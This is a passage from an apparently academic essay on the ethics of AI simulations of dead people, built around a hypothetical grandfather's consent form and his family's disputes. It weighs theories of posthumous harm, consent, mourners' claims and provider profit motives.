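George Pitcher held that the victim of the harm is the person who was once alive (Hauskeller 2017). A later event can harm that person without changing the past. Pitcher pointed out that if the world ends during the next president's term, today's president is already the second-to-last, though nothing about him has changed. In the same way, a false endorsement next year would make it true that Walter, while recording his interviews, was a man whose wishes somebody would betray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds it more promising to place the harm within the victim's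 lifetime than at the moment of the later event. It reports the objection that death leaves people with only past desires. But people usually drop their past desires themselves, as when a boy stops wanting to drive trains, and Walter never dropped his.

Pitcher's rough definition of harm, as whatever runs contrary to a person's important desires or interests, is more open to objection. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* calls it "false and useless". It does seem too broad, since it implies that a man who longed for life to exist on Mars is harmed if a probe finds none a century after his death. Feinberg avoids this result by requiring that the person have a real stake in the outcome.

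Joan Callahan argued that other values, such as the claims of heirs, explain our sense of duty to the dead. *Ante-Mortem and Post-Mortem Conundrums* ranks her critique among the most influential and tries to rebut it. Partridge offered another explanation, that living people all benefit from a practice of respecting the wills and reputations of the dead because they want the same for themselves later.

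Partridge's argument protects a signed form almost as well as Feinberg's does. The provider's living customers signed similar forms, and they could lose confidence in the company if it ignores Walter's. The argument probably offers less protection to someone like Jessica Pereira, who left no instructions.

### Vetoes and commands

Even if Walter's interests survive, some of the instructions he could have left deserve more weight than others because they demand less of people who have lives of their own. His ban on political endorsements requires only restraint. Everyone, including Irene, Daniel and the provider, can obey it at the same time, indefinitely and with almost no effort. An instruction to "keep advising my family" would instead require living people to run the service and listen to it. Feinberg's theory alone does not distinguish the two instructions, since ignoring either would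 defeat one of Walter's wants.

A command of this kind should therefore count as a permission. Walter's family may keep the advice going, but they do not wrong him by stopping it. The command binds only someone who agreed to it. *Posthumous harms* notes that many people believe breaking a deathbed promise harms the person who has died. If Irene promised Walter to keep the service running, she has a reason to do so that Daniel lacks. A trustee who accepted money for the purpose would have a similar duty. The grandchildren promised nothing, so neither Irene's promise nor the trustee's duty could oblige them to talk to the AI.

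The distinction between commands and refusals has some awkward cases. "Delete everything on the day I die" is a command, but obeying it takes little time and leaves nobody with a lasting burden, so it deserves nearly as much respect as a refusal. Conversely, a refusal such as "Nobody may ever imitate me" would deprive a widow of some comfort or, if it came from a politician, the public of satire. This is a good reason to treat even a clear veto as very strong rather than absolute.

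### Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a test that they hoped people with very different moral views could accept. Their "minimally viable permissibility principle" permits making and using a simulation of a real person if it meets five conditions.

1. The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use. They must know who is copying them and why, and should be able to try the simulation before others do. They can withdraw at any time, and a planned change in its form or use requires fresh consent.
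2. The simulation has some positive value that other people could recognise. Keeping its owner amused on a lonely evening is enough, but a fraudster's income does not count.
3. People who deal with it know what it is. A patient who hears a cancer diagnosis from a copy of her doctor might otherwise give it the trust she reserves for the doctor.
4. Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that this is the hardest condition to meet, because digital objects are easy to copy and hard to destroy.
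5. The situation does not call for the real person. A husband who is too busy to hear about his wife's day, and sends a copy of himself to listen, has missed the point of listening. Such expectations can vary, since hiring mourners for a funeral shows respect in some cultures and would seem cold in others.

A simulation that meets all five conditions is permissible, though it may still be a bad idea. Failing a condition doesn't necessarily make it wrong, because something else might justify the simulation.

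For people who died without consenting, Danaher and Nyholm suggest a waiting period, perhaps about as long as the 70 years that copyright commonly lasts after death, with possible exceptions for research on public figures. Joshua Barbeau simulated his fiancée eight years after she died, which would be more than sixty years too early. His chatbot would not meet the principle's conditions, but that alone would not show that he did something wrong.

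Walter's chats with his grandchildren meet some of the conditions. He agreed to them, they are clearly valuable, and the children can no longer talk to the real man. The third condition is harder to meet, because a label on the screen will not mean much to a four-year-old. Spitale and Germani worry that a young child who can still video-chat with a dead parent may insist that the parent is alive.

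The principle also has no means of enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* proposes combining it with enforceable legal rights and systems that control the underlying data.

### Why a single signature runs out

Danaher and Nyholm's first condition assumes that people can know what they are agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) doubt this in *Can AI be Consentful?* They argue that consent works fairly well in medicine because a patient agrees to a particular procedure, with known risks, performed by identifiable staff within a set time. A system that generates new speech has none of these limits, which causes three problems.

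One argument for putting the imitated person first is the scope problem. Suppose a voice actor allows a company to use her recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model can also produce hate speech, financial advice or a political endorsement in her voice. She could not have considered every such use when she signed, because the possible sentences are endless.

The temporality problem is that a person consents at one moment, while the simulation of her continues and changes. Further training can make it differ from what she approved. If she withdraws consent, engineers who trained parts of the model on separate portions of the data need to retrain only the part that used her recordings, but this does not remove speech that is already circulating.

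The third problem, the autonomy trap, is that a free choice can reduce a person's later freedom. She freely agrees to the voice model, and then has to live with what listeners believe she said.

The argument shows that consent to a simulation is not approval of everything it says, but such consent may still have value, because people often authorise things whose details they cannot foresee. A woman who appoints an agent does not know which contracts the agent will sign. She can set limits beforehand and dismiss the agent later, but Walter can now only set limits beforehand. Somebody else has to check what his simulation says, which is why Ren's five controls test each later use against the permission.

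Pistilli and Trevelin draw on Catherine Flick's proposal to view consent as waiving an ordinary expectation. This gives a useful rule for gaps in Walter's form. People normally expect that nobody will speak in their name. Walter waived that expectation for conversations with his grandchildren but kept it for everything the form does not mention.

### The claims of mourners

Irene's claim does not depend on any theory about the dead, because she is alive and grieving. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) reports that bereavement researchers have largely given up the idea that mourners must detach from the dead in orderly stages, and now describe grief as a bond that continues in a changed form. Spitale and Germani cite earlier work in which nearly 96% of people kept up such a bond, for instance through dreams or talking at a grave.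 Some early users of simulations have said the conversations helped with loneliness or guilt.

The 96% figure shows how common the need is, but a chatbot, unlike a grave, can offer new opinions and charge a monthly fee. Kozlovski and colleagues warn that some users turn to a chatbot compulsively instead of spending time with living people. Nora Freya Lindemann proposes treating these products as experimental therapeutic devices, which companies would have to prove safe and effective before wide use. That requirement seems sensible for a product sold as therapy, but harsh on a widow who uses an ordinary chatbot on her own.

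Survivors also have a claim to free expression. Irene's marriage is her story as well as Walter's, and she could fill a memoir with what she remembers him saying. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, went further than a memoir and made a simulation of him. At first they wanted to hear his voice again in private, but in 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed the simulation publicly as part of their campaign for gun control.

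Oliver's parents have as much right as almost anyone to speak about his death, but they could have said all of it in their own names. The simulation added the impression that their son agreed with them. That may well be true, but viewers could not check it. The script that Christopher Pelkey's sister wrote for his likeness raised the same problem in court.

Whoever controls a simulation of a dead person can make it say almost anything. Spitale and Germani report that critics call this "puppetry", and they mention a family veto over the output as one remedy. A veto would help against strangers, but it would not stop a relative from scripting the output. Survivors therefore have their strongest claim to direct a simulation when they use it for private remembrance, and a much weaker one when they use it to publish new opinions in the dead person's name.

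### Enforcement and profit

The provider has to carry out whatever Walter and Irene want. Danaher and Nyholm would by default make whoever has the most control over the simulation's effects responsible for reducing risks, which is often the company running it. Pistilli and Trevelin likewise want to shift the burden from individuals to companies. They observe that responsibility is easily lost when one firm collects the data, another trains the model and a third sells the result. If the provider had the final say, Irene would know where to complain and a court would know whom to hold liable. The provider could also step in when nobody else would, for example if a grandchild was spending every evening with the simulation.

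The objection to putting providers first is that they have a financial motive to alter the traces a person left behind. Lindemann's *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* sets out this argument by Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, which points to the revenue such companies earn from subscriptions, advertising or the sale of users' data. A simulated Walter who always had one more thing to tell Irene would be good for business, even if the real Walter would have said goodnight and gone to bed. Öhman and Floridi regard those traces as an "informational corpse", and *Digitizing Dignity* reports their rule that nobody may use them solely for profit. That rule would still leave room for a company that profits from the traces while also comforting people.

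A provider's ability to enforce rules is a poor reason to let it choose them. A bank carries out its customers' standing orders and answers for its mistakes, but it does not decide where their money goes. The provider needs some rules of its own, on matters such as fraud and child safety, and it should be able to apply them even if everyone else objects. On other matters, the provider's control over the AI is a reason to require it to follow other people's instructions and keep records that prove it did.

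### Dividing the authority

None of these claims covers every use. Walter's form is strong authority on politics but no help with software updates. Irene's grief is a reason to allow her private conversations, though it does not entitle her to run a campaign. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm, 2026) treats simulations as tools for particular contexts. Its framework starts from harm and proportionality, and lets the importance of permission, transparency, authenticity and access differ between, say, medicine and entertainment.

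Shi and DiFranzo, whose idea of relational authority also spreads control across several parties, discuss simulations of dead pets. A dog cannot leave instructions, so there is no imitated party to put first. But the customer's permission does not settle everything, because several people may have walked the dog and taken the photographs, and they may remember the dog differently.

Giving every relative a veto over every decision risks deadlock, which favours whoever likes things as they are. The simulated Walter would keep talking, and the charges to Irene's card would continue, for as long as Daniel argued. Shi and DiFranzo's right to a review without a veto avoids part of this problem. Kozlovski and colleagues describe proposals for a steward, who would have duties of care and might have to end the simulation after a set time, but they say it is unresolved who the steward should be.

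A more practical answer is to assign each kind of decision to one person and agree on a temporary, preferably reversible, arrangement for disputes. Walter could have added both to his form in two lines.

### Three disputes over Walter

The table shows what each ordering would probably mean for his family.

| Who comes first | Irene asks how he would vote | Daniel wants deletion | The provider changes the model |
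|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | The simulation declines, because he agreed only to chats with his grandchildren | The chats continue, because he permitted them | Unclear, because he left no instruction |
| His survivors | It answers her | Unclear, because Irene and Daniel are both survivors | The family decides, if the old model is still available |
| The provider | It follows company policy on politics | The account holder decides, if that is the company's policy | The change goes ahead |
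| Shared authority | It draws only on his recordings | Daniel gets a review, and his own children's access can stop meanwhile | The provider tests the new model and lets the family try it |

The form neither permits nor clearly forbids answering Irene's question. She is not a grandchild, so the permission does not cover her, but a private answer to a widow is not clearly an endorsement. A bigger problem is that there may be no correct answer. Kozlovski and colleagues point out that a person's values often leave several choices open, and that choosing among them is part of governing one's own life. Suppose Walter would have liked one candidate's housing plan and the other's honesty. He would have had to choose between them, and he never did, so any vote the simulation named would be the system's choice. Some people interviewed for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in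 bereavement support* similarly doubted whether AI could represent a dead person's "free will".

The provider could instead play Irene what Walter said about local politics in his interviews, give the date, and decline to guess the rest. She would hear her husband's real opinions without anyone inventing a vote for him. If he never told her how he voted during their marriage, declining to guess would also imitate him more accurately.

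Daniel's request is harder because deletion is permanent. *Bytes the Dust* (Barnhart, Comerci and Braun, 2025) suggests that how a simulation should be decommissioned may depend on whether it is a stand-in for the person or an extension of them. If Walter's is a stand-in, the family can retire it once nobody wants it to stand in for him. If it is in some sense part of Walter, deleting it is more like disposing of his remains, and one son should not do that alone. On either view, Walter allowed the chats but didn't require them, so the family could end them at any time if they all agreed.

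They do not agree, but no one disputes that Daniel can keep his own young children away from the simulation and ask the provider to remove messages he wrote. The provider can accommodate both without taking anything from his sister's children, who enjoy the stories. His case for deletion would be far stronger if he found a letter in which Walter had changed his mind, because Irene would then be relying on permission that Walter had withdrawn.

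Danaher and Nyholm ask for fresh consent to planned changes in a simulation's form or use, but Walter is dead and cannot consent to the new model. If every new model counted as such a change, almost any simulation on a company's servers would eventually fail their first condition. It seems more reasonable to treat a like-for-like replacement as maintenance and a new ability as a new use. Kozlovski and colleagues imagine a woman, Anne Clark, whose simulation begins as text and later gains a synthetic voice, then a video face. If Walter agreed only to written chats, a newer model that writes to his grandchildren is still within his permission, but one that telephones them in his voice is not.

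As with a licensed voice, the provider should test even a like-for-like replacement model, using questions that Walter's family will ask. His eldest grandchild, for example, may well ask Grandpa whom to vote for after turning eighteen. If the new model names a candidate, the provider should keep the old one. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the provider should go back to playing Walter's recordings, which no update can change.
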